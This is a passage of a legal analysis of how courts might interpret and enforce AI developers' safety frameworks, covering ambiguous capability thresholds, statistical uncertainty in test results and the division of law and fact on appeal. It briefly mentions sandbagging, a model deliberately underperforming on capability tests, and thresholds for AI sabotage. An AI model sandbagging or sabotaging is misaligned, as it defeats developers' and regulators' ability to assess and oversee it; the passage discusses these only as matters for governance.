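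Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, included an ambiguous threshold that referred to AI compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. These differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In April the company clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The July version includes an example in which a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, so a year at double the rate multiplies it by about 81 (9 × 9), as two normal years would.

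No test result could have shown which meaning Anthropic intended. In a dispute about a model from March, a reviewer would also have to decide whether the April wording explained the February wording or changed it. Anthropic says the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but a developer accused of a breach would have an obvious motive to describe an amendment that helps it as a clarification.

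Vagueness is more common in the thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use certain weapons. OpenAI's equivalent is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Nobody knows how much help counts as significant, and the word has no second meaning here that a judge could choose instead.

Definitions can narrow the uncertainty. OpenAI measures assistance against the tools available in 2021, and it defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a biology graduate counts as one. In its threshold for automated research, Anthropic defines a cost as "competitive" if it is within a factor of five. Neither company gives a number for "significantly" or "meaningful".

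Solum thinks courts must deal with the two problems differently. Context usually resolves an ambiguity. If a room was so cool that people put on sweaters, "cool" refers to its temperature, not its style. But someone who understands "tall" perfectly still can't say whether it covers a man of five feet eleven. Solum uses "interpretation" only for discovering what words mean in the language, and he calls giving them legal effect "construction". In what he calls the "construction zone", where the meaning of the words doesn't settle the question, a judge has to rely on something else, such as precedent, the purpose of the law or a principle about whose view should prevail.

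John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport think interpretation can settle even vague terms, because the evidence will usually favor one side of the line. Solum replies in a footnote that someone who asks a friend not to invite tall men to a party has no exact limit, such as six feet, in mind. In *The Power of Interpretation*, McGinnis (2021) accepts that there is a construction zone but argues that it is small.

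For safety frameworks, this disagreement mainly affects how long a judge should keep looking for what the words mean. A developer may have internal memos, drafts or earlier decisions that show roughly how much help it had in mind, and a judge should look for these before concluding that the wording doesn't settle the question. But there is no number to find if the company wrote "significantly" because its staff could not agree on one.

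### Technical terms

Some words are unclear only to outsiders. The US Supreme Court considered how to read such words in *Great Northern Railway v. Merchants Elevator* (1922), a case about an $80 freight charge. Railroads had to file tariffs, lists of their rates and rules, with the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, and they could not charge anything the tariff did not include. A tariff resembles a safety framework in that a company wrote it and was then legally bound by it.

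The railroad had carried 16 carloads of corn to Willmar, Minnesota, where grain entering the state was inspected, and then sent them on to Anoka. It charged $5 a car for the change of destination. The shipper relied on an exception for grain held on the track for inspection and for related "disposition orders". The parties agreed on the facts but disagreed about whether an order to send the corn to Anoka fell within the exception. The railroad argued that the Commission had to decide that question before any court could hear the case.

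Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote the Court's opinion, accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the exception, but he held that the courts could decide the case themselves because the tariff used words in their ordinary sense. Reading such words is a question of law, whether they appear in a tariff or in any other document. The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach in 1937 to a rule about combining freight rates, in which it found no technical language.

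Brandeis treated technical words differently. If a document uses a word in a special trade sense, what the trade means by it is a question of fact, and someone has to establish that meaning from evidence before a court can read the document. His example was an earlier case about whether a tariff for "lumber" covered oak railway ties. Witnesses from the lumber and railroad businesses flatly contradicted one another, and rereading the tariff would not have shown who was right.

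He also distinguished a case about boxcars. A shipper had paid for the inside doors that kept grain in the cars and wanted the railroad to reimburse him. The tariff didn't address this, so the parties were arguing about what equipment a railroad should reasonably supply. Deciding that required the judgment of people who knew the business.

A single phrase in a safety framework can raise all these problems. OpenAI's definition of High cybersecurity capability, for example, refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A judge might take "hardened" to mean tough, but security engineers use it for systems whose owners have removed unnecessary software, closed unused connections and tightened the settings. Experts could testify about that usage, but even if the judge accepted their testimony, "reasonably" would still be vague, and someone would have to decide whether the simulated networks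 in OpenAI's tests were hardened enough to count.

*Great Northern* is only a partial guide. Brandeis was deciding whether the Commission or the courts should rule first, not how much weight a court should give the railroad's own opinion. He left technical meanings to the Commission so that a tariff would mean the same thing everywhere. California has no such body for safety frameworks, so a trial court would have to hear expert testimony on those meanings itself.

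His treatment of ordinary words is easier to apply to a safety framework. He treats a disagreement about their meaning as a question of law even when both readings are reasonable. On that approach, the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would not become a question for AI experts just because OpenAI admitted that its wording was ambiguous.

### From scores to ability

Problems with the tests can affect different steps. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses, including finishing its latest round of tests three days after a three-month interval expired. The date the tests finished was a matter of fact, but deciding whether they were late took some interpretation because the policy had not clearly defined the interval.

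Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it attempt a question many times and keeping the best answer. This lapse doesn't change the scores, but it makes them weaker evidence of the model's ability, because a model that scores below its full ability may look safer than it is. Anthropic, which was assessing its own tests, considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low.

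Another lapse concerned a safety margin in the policy, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and it explained that existing techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. So even when a provision's meaning is clear, the developer may have no reliable way to show compliance.

Even good tests don't measure ability exactly. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that its decision about a threshold reflects both the scores and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

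Anthropic ran into the same gap in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". AI News reports that Anthropic refers to a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. The words of a threshold can be clear even when the evidence about a model is not, so this is not ambiguity in Solum's sense.

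### Checking the safeguards

The last step can require repeating the earlier ones on a smaller scale. Some safeguards are easy to check, such as whether the developer encrypted the model's weights. Others must meet a standard. For example, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, and OpenAI describes the safeguards in the framework's appendix as illustrations, not a definitive checklist. Someone has to decide what "sufficiently" means, find out how well the safeguards performed and judge whether that was good enough.

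A developer can make this easier by stating its promise as a comparison. Anthropic says in its voluntary policy that its filters against biological and chemical misuse will be at least as robust as an earlier set, its first Constitutional Classifiers. A tester could attack both sets and compare the results, although the parties might still argue about which attacks to use.

### A worked example: 18 tasks out of 40

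When a result is close, much can depend on the framework's wording. Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence: "If a model can complete half of Class C tasks, we will restrict it to vetted customers." Class C is a large collection of simulated break-ins to company networks. The developer draws 40 of these tasks at random, and its new model completes 18. The developer then releases the model to everyone.

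The model completed 45% of the sample, and that is also the best estimate of how much of the whole class it could complete. But 40 tasks are not many, and the sample may have happened to include more than its share of hard ones. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For a success rate *p* in *n* tasks, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

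where *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% level of confidence. With *p* = 0.45 and *n* = 40, this comes to (0.498 ± 0.161) / 1.096, or about 31% to 60%. Half lies well inside that range. Indeed, a model that could complete exactly half of the class would score 18 or lower about 32% of the time.

Whether the developer broke its framework depends on what the framework requires when a test leaves this much doubt. If the best estimate governs, the developer complied, because 45% is below half. If the developer must act unless it can rule out the capability, it should have restricted the model, because the result is compatible with a success rate as high as 60%. If the framework requires action only after tests have established the capability, the developer had no duty to restrict the model.

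With 40 tasks and a 95% level of confidence, the developer could rule out a success rate of half only if the model completed 13 or fewer, and could establish that rate only if the model completed 27 or more. For every score from 14 to 19, following the best estimate gives the opposite result from requiring the developer to rule the capability out.

The rule also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. If the model completed 180 of 400 tasks, the success rate would still be 45%, but the top of the interval would fall just below half. A developer that has to rule the capability out therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test. If it must act only when the capability is established, it has a reason to keep its tests small, because small tests rarely establish that a model has the capability.

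Suppose the state then hires a second team, which gives the model better software for issuing commands and tracking its progress. The model completes 23 of the same 40 tasks, or 57.5%, with an interval of about 42% to 71%.

| What the framework requires | 18 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the best estimate is at least half | No restriction needed | Restriction needed |
| Act unless tests rule out half | Restriction needed | Restriction needed |
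| Act only if tests establish at least half | No restriction needed | No restriction needed |

The second result matters only if the best estimate governs. Under either of the other rules, the parties could argue about the new software for months without affecting the outcome, so it would be better for the court to decide what the framework means before it hears from the engineers.

If the best estimate does govern, the parties have several disagreements that look alike because they all concern the number 23. One is about the framework's text, which applies if a model "can" complete half of the tasks but does not specify whose tools the model may use. The developer may say the framework meant the developer's own standard software, and the state may say it meant the best software an attacker could obtain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses this point by saying that OpenAI's tests should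 approximate what an adversary could extract from the model using the best tools currently available.

Another disagreement concerns measurement. The developer may suspect that the second team gave the model hints, counted partial successes or had a lucky run. The parties can investigate by reading the logs and running both versions of the test several more times. The Wilson interval can't settle this, because it accounts for sampling luck but not for poor tools or generous scoring.

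The remaining disagreement is about judgment. The parties may accept both scores and agree that the framework refers to an attacker's tools, but still disagree about whether a real attacker would have software as good as the second team's, or about how to weigh two flawed tests. More data would help, but someone would still have to decide how much to rely on each result.

### Rules for doubtful results

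The invented framework needed a rule for doubtful results but had none. Real frameworks are often no clearer. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk. As an example, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

A critic could read the example as a promise to do the same in future, while OpenAI could answer that it was only describing some past decisions. The sentence about ruling out is in the past tense, which favors OpenAI, but OpenAI offered it to explain a commitment in the present tense. A court could reasonably conclude that the company must leave some margin for error, without holding that it must treat every doubtful model as dangerous.

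OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows why such a rule can matter. On August 7, 2026, while still developing the model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. At the Critical level, the 2025 Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced stricter security and monitoring that day and paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but it did not announce a halt to all development.

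On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had run more tests and now believed the model met the Critical threshold. If being unable to rule out a threshold counts as reaching it, the requirement to halt applied from early August, unless the new controls already provided the safeguards it called for. If the best estimate governs, the requirement may not have applied until OpenAI reached its later conclusion. The Preparedness Framework was probably not OpenAI's binding document under SB 53 by then, but the same problem would arise under any binding framework.

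The Preparedness Framework does include some narrower rules for cases of doubt. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will begin work on safeguards before making a formal determination. If a model performs worse on tests than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging, one possible response is to assume a conservative upper bound on its ability.

Some thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy allow for uncertainty. One covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The threshold for novel weapons covers systems that "can" substitute for scarce human experts. A judge who compared the two might infer that Anthropic intended to act on weaker evidence of sabotage than of help with weapons.

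If a framework has no rule for handling scientific uncertainty, a court has to supply one. It might choose the best estimate, because people ordinarily say that a model "can" do something when they think it probably can. Or it might choose caution, because the legislature wanted to prevent catastrophes. Solum would call either choice construction. But the choice would apply to every model under the same provision, so it belongs with the meaning of the framework rather than the evidence about one model, even though it concerns scientific uncertainty.

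### Two tests for sorting a dispute

To work out what kind of dispute it has, a court can ask whether the parties would still disagree if they agreed on all the data, and whether its ruling would also be binding for the next model. If both are true, the dispute is probably about what the framework means.

The choice between relying on the best estimate and ruling the capability out passes both tests. The developer and the state can agree that the model completed 18 of 40 tasks and still disagree about the duty to restrict it, and the court's answer will also apply to the next model. The accusation that the second team gave hints fails both tests. Agreement on what the team did would settle it, and it has no bearing on any other model.

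Parties who agree on the data can still disagree about something other than the meaning of the text. In the example of the virologists who doubted a model's laboratory instructions, everyone could accept the test scores and the experts' opinions and still disagree about whether the model could help someone make a weapon, which is a matter of judgment. A stricter version of the question, which would identify such disagreements, is whether the parties would still disagree if they also agreed on exactly what the model could do.

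The question about the next model can also mislead. Suppose a court finds that a test of command-line skills is a poor substitute for a test of long-range autonomy. That finding would be relevant to later models too, but it is about the science of testing, not the wording of any framework. Similarly, Brandeis considered the trade meaning of "lumber" a question of fact, although the answer would presumably have mattered for every later shipment of railway ties. Even an answer about wording lasts only until the developer changes the wording, which Anthropic did roughly once a month in the spring of 2026.

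Both tests work worst on vague standards, because a vague word can get its meaning from the cases in which courts apply it. Suppose a framework requires safeguards for any model that would "significantly help" a novice make a weapon. In the first case, the parties agree that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 12%, and the court decides that this increase is not significant. In the second, another model raises the chance from 10% to 40%, and the court decides that this increase is significant.

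Neither court has defined "significantly", but their decisions have made the word less vague. If a third model raises the chance to 25%, the lawyers will argue about which of the earlier models it resembles. Each decision applied the standard to one model and also supplied part of the standard's meaning, so neither test can put the decision wholly on one side. Constitutional law has developed in a similar way. Solum points out that the First Amendment doesn't mention billboards, yet courts have developed rules about them while applying it.

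Safety frameworks may never attract enough lawsuits for courts to do this. Only a state's attorney general can sue for the statutory penalties, each developer chooses its own words, and those words change often. Developers will therefore make most of the decisions that apply their frameworks. Each time OpenAI explains in a system card why a model did or did not reach High capability, it adds evidence of what it means by "High". A court would have good reason to consult that record, but a developer's record could be perfectly consistent even if the developer had always read its thresholds in its own favor.

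## How courts divide mixed questions of law and fact

If a trial judge rules that a developer broke its framework and the developer appeals, the appeals court will decide for itself what the framework means. It will usually accept the judge's findings on which tests the developer ran and when. Whether those facts satisfy the framework is a mixed question of law and fact, and American courts have disagreed for a century about how closely to review a judge's answer to it.

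Courts' rules on mixed questions of law and fact govern how much one tribunal defers to another's decision, so they don't require a trial judge to defer to a defendant. But they are the most developed guide to which parts of a compliance finding involve legal work and which involve weighing evidence.

### The definition of a mixed question

The usual definition of a mixed question comes from a footnote in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982). Black employees at a railway-car plant in Bessemer, Alabama, challenged a seniority system under which most workers who moved to another department lost their seniority. Federal law allowed the system unless its unequal effects resulted from an intention to discriminate. The trial judge found no such intention, but the appeal court examined the evidence itself and found one.

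The Supreme Court reversed the appeal court's decision. Intention here meant people's actual motives, so it was purely a question of fact, and the appeal court could reject the trial judge's answer only for clear error, which requires a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. In the footnote, the Court contrasted this with a mixed question, in which the historical facts are admitted or established, the rule is undisputed, and the issue is whether the facts satisfy the rule. The Court noted that appeal courts disagreed about how to review mixed questions, but it did not resolve the disagreement.

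Jon Newman, a federal judge for more than fifty years, thinks the word "mixed" has misled people. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, Newman (2026) says that law and fact stay separate, unlike the gin and vermouth in a martini. Courts usually use "mixed question" for the further task of applying the law to the facts.

The case suggests that some disputes that seem to be about applying a framework are purely factual. One example from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is the date on which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reached its view on autonomy, which depends only on what certain people thought and when.

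The definition also assumes that the facts are already established. Nobody in the Pullman case had to estimate how the seniority system worked. In a framework case, the court must settle what the model can do before it reaches the mixed question.

### The Lakeridge test

In *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), the Supreme Court answered the question it had left open. Bankruptcy law sometimes lets a judge approve a company's reorganization plan over a creditor's objection if another group of creditors who stand to lose by the plan accepts it. The consent of an "insider" doesn't count. Lakeridge, the bankrupt company, owed more than $10 million to U.S. Bank, which rejected its plan. It also owed $2.76 million to its owner, MBP, which was plainly an insider.

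Kathleen Bartlett, a member of MBP's board, offered to sell MBP's $2.76 million claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000. Rabkin bought it and consented to the plan. He and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship, and U.S. Bank argued that this made him an insider too. The bankruptcy judge disagreed, finding that Rabkin had made a speculative investment after adequate research and that the couple lived apart and managed their money separately.

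Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, divided that decision into three questions. Which legal test to use for an insider was a question of law, on which an appeal court owes the judge no deference. The test in this case depended on whether the sale was at arm's length, meaning that the two sides dealt with each other as strangers would. What Rabkin and Bartlett did, and why, was a question of historical fact, on which the appeal court had to defer to the judge. The third, mixed question was whether the sale, given those facts, was one that strangers might have made.

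Kagan wrote that the standard of review depends on "whether answering it entails primarily legal or factual work". The work is legal when applying a broad standard requires the judge to develop it in ways that later courts can use, and an appeal court should then normally decide the question independently. The work is factual when the judge has to weigh evidence, assess witnesses and make sense of details that won't recur, and an appeal court should then usually defer.

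The arm's-length question was factual on this test because it required the judge to weigh many details of one relationship and one sale. Kagan also found very little law to clarify. Courts had used the idea of an arm's-length deal for decades without needing to elaborate it, so a fresh decision by an appeal court would not have helped in later cases. The Court therefore held that the bankruptcy judge's answer could stand unless it was clearly wrong.

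Appeal courts that defer in this way can still correct a judge who misunderstands what "arm's length" means or invents a new test for it. They can also refine the standard if lower courts start to apply it differently. Constitutional standards are an exception to this deference, because appeal courts often apply them independently even when the work is mostly factual.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by three other justices, agreed with the result but pointed out that it depended on the legal test, which the Court had taken as given. If the right test had been how closely Rabkin resembled the insiders listed in the statute, applying it might have required more legal work, and the Court might have chosen independent review.

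Her point also applies to capability thresholds. Suppose a framework covers models that "significantly help" a novice make a weapon. If a court reads this to mean that the model at least doubles a novice's chance of success, almost all the remaining work is factual. If it reads the phrase to mean help that a responsible company would not ignore, each application requires a judgment about responsibility, which looks much more like legal work. The court's choice of reading therefore partly determines who makes the final decision on whether a particular model meets the threshold.

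### Evidence that is evenly balanced

*Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), a Supreme Court case about veterans' benefits, comes closer to the problem of doubtful test results. The law required the Department of Veterans Affairs to give a veteran the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence on an important point was in "approximate balance". Joshua Bufkin, an Air Force veteran, sought benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed him with it, and two others concluded he didn't meet the criteria. A fourth thought he had the disorder but added that other doctors might disagree.

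Bufkin argued that the medical opinions were close enough to a tie. The department's appeal board weighed the opinions rather than counting them. It found one of the negative reports especially persuasive and noted that the doctor who made the clear positive diagnosis had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records. The board concluded that the evidence was not in approximate balance and denied the claim. A specialized court, which reviews the board's legal conclusions independently and its factual findings for clear error, upheld the decision.

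Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, said that a veteran raises a question of law by arguing that the board misunderstood "approximate balance" or gave the benefit of the doubt to the wrong side. Bufkin argued instead that the evidence was closer than the board thought, which Thomas considered a mostly factual question. The board has to decide how persuasive each piece of evidence is and then compare the two sides, and Thomas regarded both steps as weighing evidence.

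A cautious rule for doubtful results resembles the benefit of the doubt, except that it protects the public. Suppose the framework in the virologists' example had included the sentence "If the evidence that a model could enable a weapon is evenly balanced, we will assume that it could." Three of the five virologists thought the model's instructions would fail. The rule's meaning determines whether a three-to-two split can ever count as "evenly balanced." Deciding whether these five opinions are evenly balanced also requires considering what each virologist read, how much each knew about the relevant methods, and how good their reasons were.

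If the trial judge weighed the opinions slightly wrong, an appeal court would probably leave the finding alone. But if the judge applied the rule backwards and cleared the model because nobody had proved it dangerous, the appeal court would correct that mistake, no matter how carefully the judge had weighed the opinions.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She argued that "approximate balance" is a legal standard whose meaning courts would develop case by case, and compared it to probable cause, the grounds that police generally need for a search. Appeals courts decide independently whether police had probable cause, even though the answer depends heavily on the facts.

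Thomas replied that probable cause is a constitutional standard. It also depends on what a hypothetical reasonable officer could have concluded, and court decisions gradually develop it into rules that police can follow before they search. By contrast, a decision about Bufkin's four doctors was unlikely to guide anyone else.

The comparison with police counts against treating a capability threshold as purely factual. A developer, like a police officer, needs to know which side of the line it is on before it acts. If appeal courts ruled on how much help counts as "significant", developers could follow those rulings in later release decisions, although there may be too few lawsuits for that.

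### Whether a court may review, and how closely

Whether a court can review a decision is separate from how much it must defer to that decision. In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), an immigration judge had ruled that removing a man from the United States would not cause his son, an American citizen, "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". Congress had barred courts from reviewing many immigration decisions, except on questions of law. The Supreme Court held that whether settled facts meet the hardship standard is a mixed question, which counts as a question of law under that exception, so courts could review it. They would still have to defer because the inquiry is so factual, according to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases.

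Newman found some of the Court's language surprising, because if even a mixed question that depends heavily on facts is a "question of law", the Lakeridge test might seem unnecessary. He thinks the Bufkin decision removed this doubt a year later by applying the test again.

In *Urias-Orellana et al. v. Bondi* (2026), the Supreme Court explained that Wilkinson's case was about which decisions courts can review at all and had no bearing on how closely they should review them. The new case concerned a Salvadoran family seeking asylum. Douglas Urias-Orellana testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The immigration judge believed him but decided that the threats did not amount to persecution.

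The facts were therefore undisputed, and the family argued that an appeal court should decide independently whether those facts amounted to persecution. The Court unanimously disagreed on March 4, 2026, in an opinion by Justice Jackson. She read the immigration statute, in light of its history and an earlier decision, as requiring courts to defer on the whole determination, including how the law applied to the facts. A court could overturn it only if any reasonable decision-maker would have had to reach the opposite conclusion.

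Undisputed facts thus do not guarantee independent review. The parties in the Lakeridge case had also stopped arguing about what Rabkin did, and review there was still not independent. In the asylum case, the family's lawyers had accepted the legal test as well as the facts. Under that test, death threats count as past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm. The government agreed that a court would review a challenge to the test independently.

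A legislature can therefore settle the matter in advance. California, New York and Illinois did not do so in their AI laws, so each state's courts apply that state's general rules.

### The tests in California and New York

California's Supreme Court set out its general rule in *Crocker National Bank v. San Francisco* (1989), a tax dispute over whether a bank's data-processing equipment was a fixture, meaning part of the building, or personal property. The court reviews the choice of a legal rule independently and upholds findings of historical fact if substantial evidence supports them. It treats a mixed question as predominantly factual, and defers, if answering it mainly takes experience with human affairs. If the answer requires critical thought about legal principles and the values behind them, the question is predominantly legal and the court reviews it independently. The court held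 that the fixture question was predominantly legal.

This language closely resembles a 1984 opinion by Judge William Norris of the federal Ninth Circuit in a case about a warrantless search. As Newman recounts, Norris associated factual questions with experience with "the mainsprings of human conduct" and legal questions with the values that "animate legal principles."

Neither description fits a capability threshold very well. Experience of human affairs helps a judge decide whether a driver was careless, but neither it nor legal principles help much in deciding whether a language model could guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. The judge would have to rely on experts. Choosing between experts means weighing evidence, so a California appeal court would probably treat the finding as predominantly factual. That would stretch the test's words, though, and a developer that lost at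 trial could fairly argue that the usual reason for deference was missing.

That developer could cite *Haworth v. Superior Court* (2010). A patient lost an arbitration against her surgeon, then learned that the arbitrator, a retired judge, had not disclosed a public censure for his conduct on the bench. Because the facts were undisputed and the test was objective, the California Supreme Court decided independently whether the censure would make a reasonable person doubt his impartiality. If the parties agreed on exactly how much a model would help a novice, whether that help was "significant" would be a fairly similar question.

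In New York, the scope of review depends more on which court is reviewing than on the type of question. The Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeal court, can review facts as well as law. The state's highest court explained in *Northern Westchester Professional Park Associates v. Town of Bedford* (1983) that, after a trial without a jury, the Appellate Division may enter the judgment it thinks the facts warrant, though in a close case it takes into account that the trial judge saw the witnesses.

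New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, generally decides only questions of law. In criminal cases, where mixed questions often come before it, it usually accepts the lower courts' answers if the record supports them. A developer that lost at trial in New York would have a better chance than in California of persuading an intermediate court to reconsider the evidence on its model, but a poor chance of persuading the Court of Appeals to do so.

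### Judge or jury

The trial court decides a mixed question first, before any appeal. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides the whole question. In a jury trial, the jury finds the facts and the judge decides what the law is, which leaves it unclear who should apply the law to the facts.

Newman describes three ways to divide a mixed question between judge and jury. The judge can tell the jury in advance how the law applies to every set of facts it might find, but there are usually too many combinations for this to be possible. The judge can also ask the jury specific factual questions and apply the law to its answers. Most often, the judge explains the law in general terms and lets the jury apply it.

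The choice would matter a great deal in the dispute about 18 tasks out of 40. If the judge asked the jury specific questions, the jury might decide whether the second team gave the model hints and whether a real attacker could obtain equally good software, and the judge would then decide whether the framework required restrictions. If the judge gave only general instructions, the jury would decide whether the model "can complete half of Class C tasks" and return a verdict, and nobody would know whether the jury had doubted the second team's honesty or misunderstood the threshold.

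It is uncertain whether a California developer could have a jury. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), district attorneys sued a company over its marketing of a mortgage-payment service. They sought civil penalties, an injunction and refunds under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its false advertising law. The company demanded a jury, but the California Supreme Court held that a judge should try both claims, even though the state sought penalties.

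The court's reasons were partly historical. The state's constitution preserves the right to a jury as it existed in 1850. At that time, juries heard actions "at law", typically for money, while judges sitting "in equity" granted flexible remedies such as injunctions. The court regarded the two consumer laws as essentially equitable. Their standards are broad, and the legislature had left judges to decide case by case what counts as unfair or deceptive.

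The court limited its holding to those two laws, so it did not settle who would find the facts under SB 53. The case for a jury is stronger under SB 53 because its penalty section provides for a sum of money and does not mention an injunction, which makes a suit under it resemble an old action at law to collect a penalty. A developer could also cite *Tull v. United States* (1987), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties under the Clean Water Act had a right to a jury on liability, though not on the amount of the penalty. But that decision rests on the Seventh Amendment, which does not bind state courts.

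The Attorney General could answer that SB 53 is a modern regulatory scheme with no equivalent in 1850, and that judges need to develop the meaning of vague words in a framework, such as "appropriate", gradually, as they do with "unfair". The second argument is awkward because a developer, rather than the legislature, chose those words.

His choice of statute might therefore determine whether a judge or a jury finds the facts. He brought the November 2026 suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, so a judge will try that claim. If he added a breach of SB 53 as one of the "unlawful" practices, the same judge would decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework, but a jury might have to decide that if he sued for SB 53's own penalties.

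Even in a jury trial, the judge would usually decide what the framework means. California judges interpret written documents themselves unless the meaning depends on conflicting testimony, in which case a jury resolves the conflict. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this exception for contracts in *City of Hope v. Genentech* (2008). It might also apply to a framework if security engineers gave conflicting testimony about what their profession means by "hardened".

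A judge's decision would be more useful to other developers than a jury's verdict, because a jury gives no reasons. After a trial without a jury, a California judge must explain the factual and legal basis for the decision if a party asks in time, so later readers could see how much help the judge thought was "significant".

### Whether law and fact differ in kind

The Supreme Court has admitted that these labels do not always describe a real difference. In a 1985 case about a confession, which Newman quotes, it wrote that calling something a question of law or of fact is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". This means judges may first decide who should answer a question and then choose the label that produces that result.

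Henry Monaghan, in *Constitutional Fact Review* (1985), defended a modest version of the distinction between law and fact. He treated declaring the law, identifying the facts, and applying the law to those facts as three separate tasks. A declaration of law covers a whole class of cases, whereas a finding of fact concerns one event. Application draws on both, but nothing about the task determines whether a trial judge, a jury or an appeal court should do it, so each legal system has to choose.

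On Monaghan's view, the science does not fully settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a court accepts expert evidence that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 10% to 25%, whether this is "significant" help is still a separate question. Trusting the experts on the numbers would not automatically give the court a reason to trust them on that question.

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo went further in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2003), arguing that legal questions are themselves questions of fact, such as what a legislature enacted and what its words mean. In their view, legal and factual questions don't differ in kind. Courts tend to call a question legal when they want a judge to answer it, often because the answer will be general, and factual when they want to leave it to a jury.

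Brandeis's treatment of "lumber" supports them, since he called part of a legal document's meaning a question of fact.

If Allen and Pardo are right, a court reviewing whether a model "could enable a weapon" should ask who is likely to answer that question well and whether other developers need a uniform answer, not whether the question is by nature legal or factual. This approach is more candid but gives lawyers less guidance, because people can argue endlessly about who is best placed to judge a language model. Under Monaghan's division, a judge at least knows which findings to write down separately.

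Newman accepts that courts follow the Lakeridge test but doubts its logic. He argues that applying a legal standard to facts makes the standard more precise, however many facts the judge considers, and that this sounds like legal work. He suspects that the importance of a clear rule explains the pattern better in at least some cases. On this account, courts review probable cause independently because they want clear rules for police searches, and they leave negligence to juries because they have little hope of a precise rule for carelessness. He offers this as a hypothesis that needs more research.

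In Lakeridge, Kagan considered both what kind of question the case raised, as Monaghan would, and which court was better suited to answer it, as Allen and Pardo would. The two approaches usually lead to the same result, but they can differ when a question is scientific but recurs, as questions about AI tests often do.

### Applying the test to a compliance finding

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows how an appeal court might treat the steps between choosing the right document and checking the safeguards.

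| Step | A question from the dispute | Main kind of work | Likely review on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. What the text means | Does a model need the misalignment safeguards if it lacks long-range autonomy? | Legal | Independent |
| 3. What the tests showed | How often did Irregular's testers have to tell the model to continue? | Factual | Deferential |
| 4. What the model can do | Could it have carried out a long attack if software had supplied the prompts? | Factual, with expert evidence | Deferential |
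| 5. Whether that meets the provision | Does an attack that relies on automated prompts happen without human direction? | Mostly legal | Probably independent |

Step 4 fits the factual category because the judge has to draw an inference from test results and choose between experts. Writing for the Supreme Court, Kagan described the arm's-length finding similarly, as a factual inference from undisputed basic facts. The trial judge would have heard the experts and read the logs, and three appeal judges would have no more expertise in computer science.

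But one of Kagan's reasons for deference is weaker here. She had in mind details that "utterly resist generalization", such as who paid Rabkin's bills. Whether Terminal-Bench is a good proxy for long-range autonomy could come up for dozens of models. Two trial judges might answer differently, and an appeal court that deferred to both would leave two companies with the same evidence under opposite rulings. The court could avoid this by reviewing the value of a test more closely than the conclusion about one model, though the Lakeridge opinion does not expressly provide for that.

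Step 5 can't be classified the same way for every provision, because the amount of legal work varies. If a threshold is half of Class C tasks and the court has found that the model can complete 55% of them, the court only has to compare two numbers. The question about automated prompts is also easy to classify, because the answer would apply to any model that needs prompting. Although it arose as a question of application, it concerns the unsettled meaning of "human direction", so an appeal court should answer it independently.

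Words of degree are the hardest to classify as law or fact. One example is the finding that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 25%, under a framework that covers "significant" help. If the parties dispute the figures, the question is mostly factual, and the Bufkin decision favors deference. If they agree on the figures, witnesses can't help the judge any further, and the only remaining question is whether that much help is "significant". An appeal court can decide that as well as a trial judge can, and its answer would guide the developer's next release. The Haworth decision and Newman's suggestion about clear rules both support independent review in that situation.

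The Lakeridge decision is the main obstacle to that conclusion, because the Court deferred there even though the basic facts were no longer in dispute. But the meaning of dealing at arm's length was already settled in that case. A court that decides what "significantly" means in a safety framework would be defining the term for the first time, which is legal work.

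## Whether a defendant's own risk judgment receives deference

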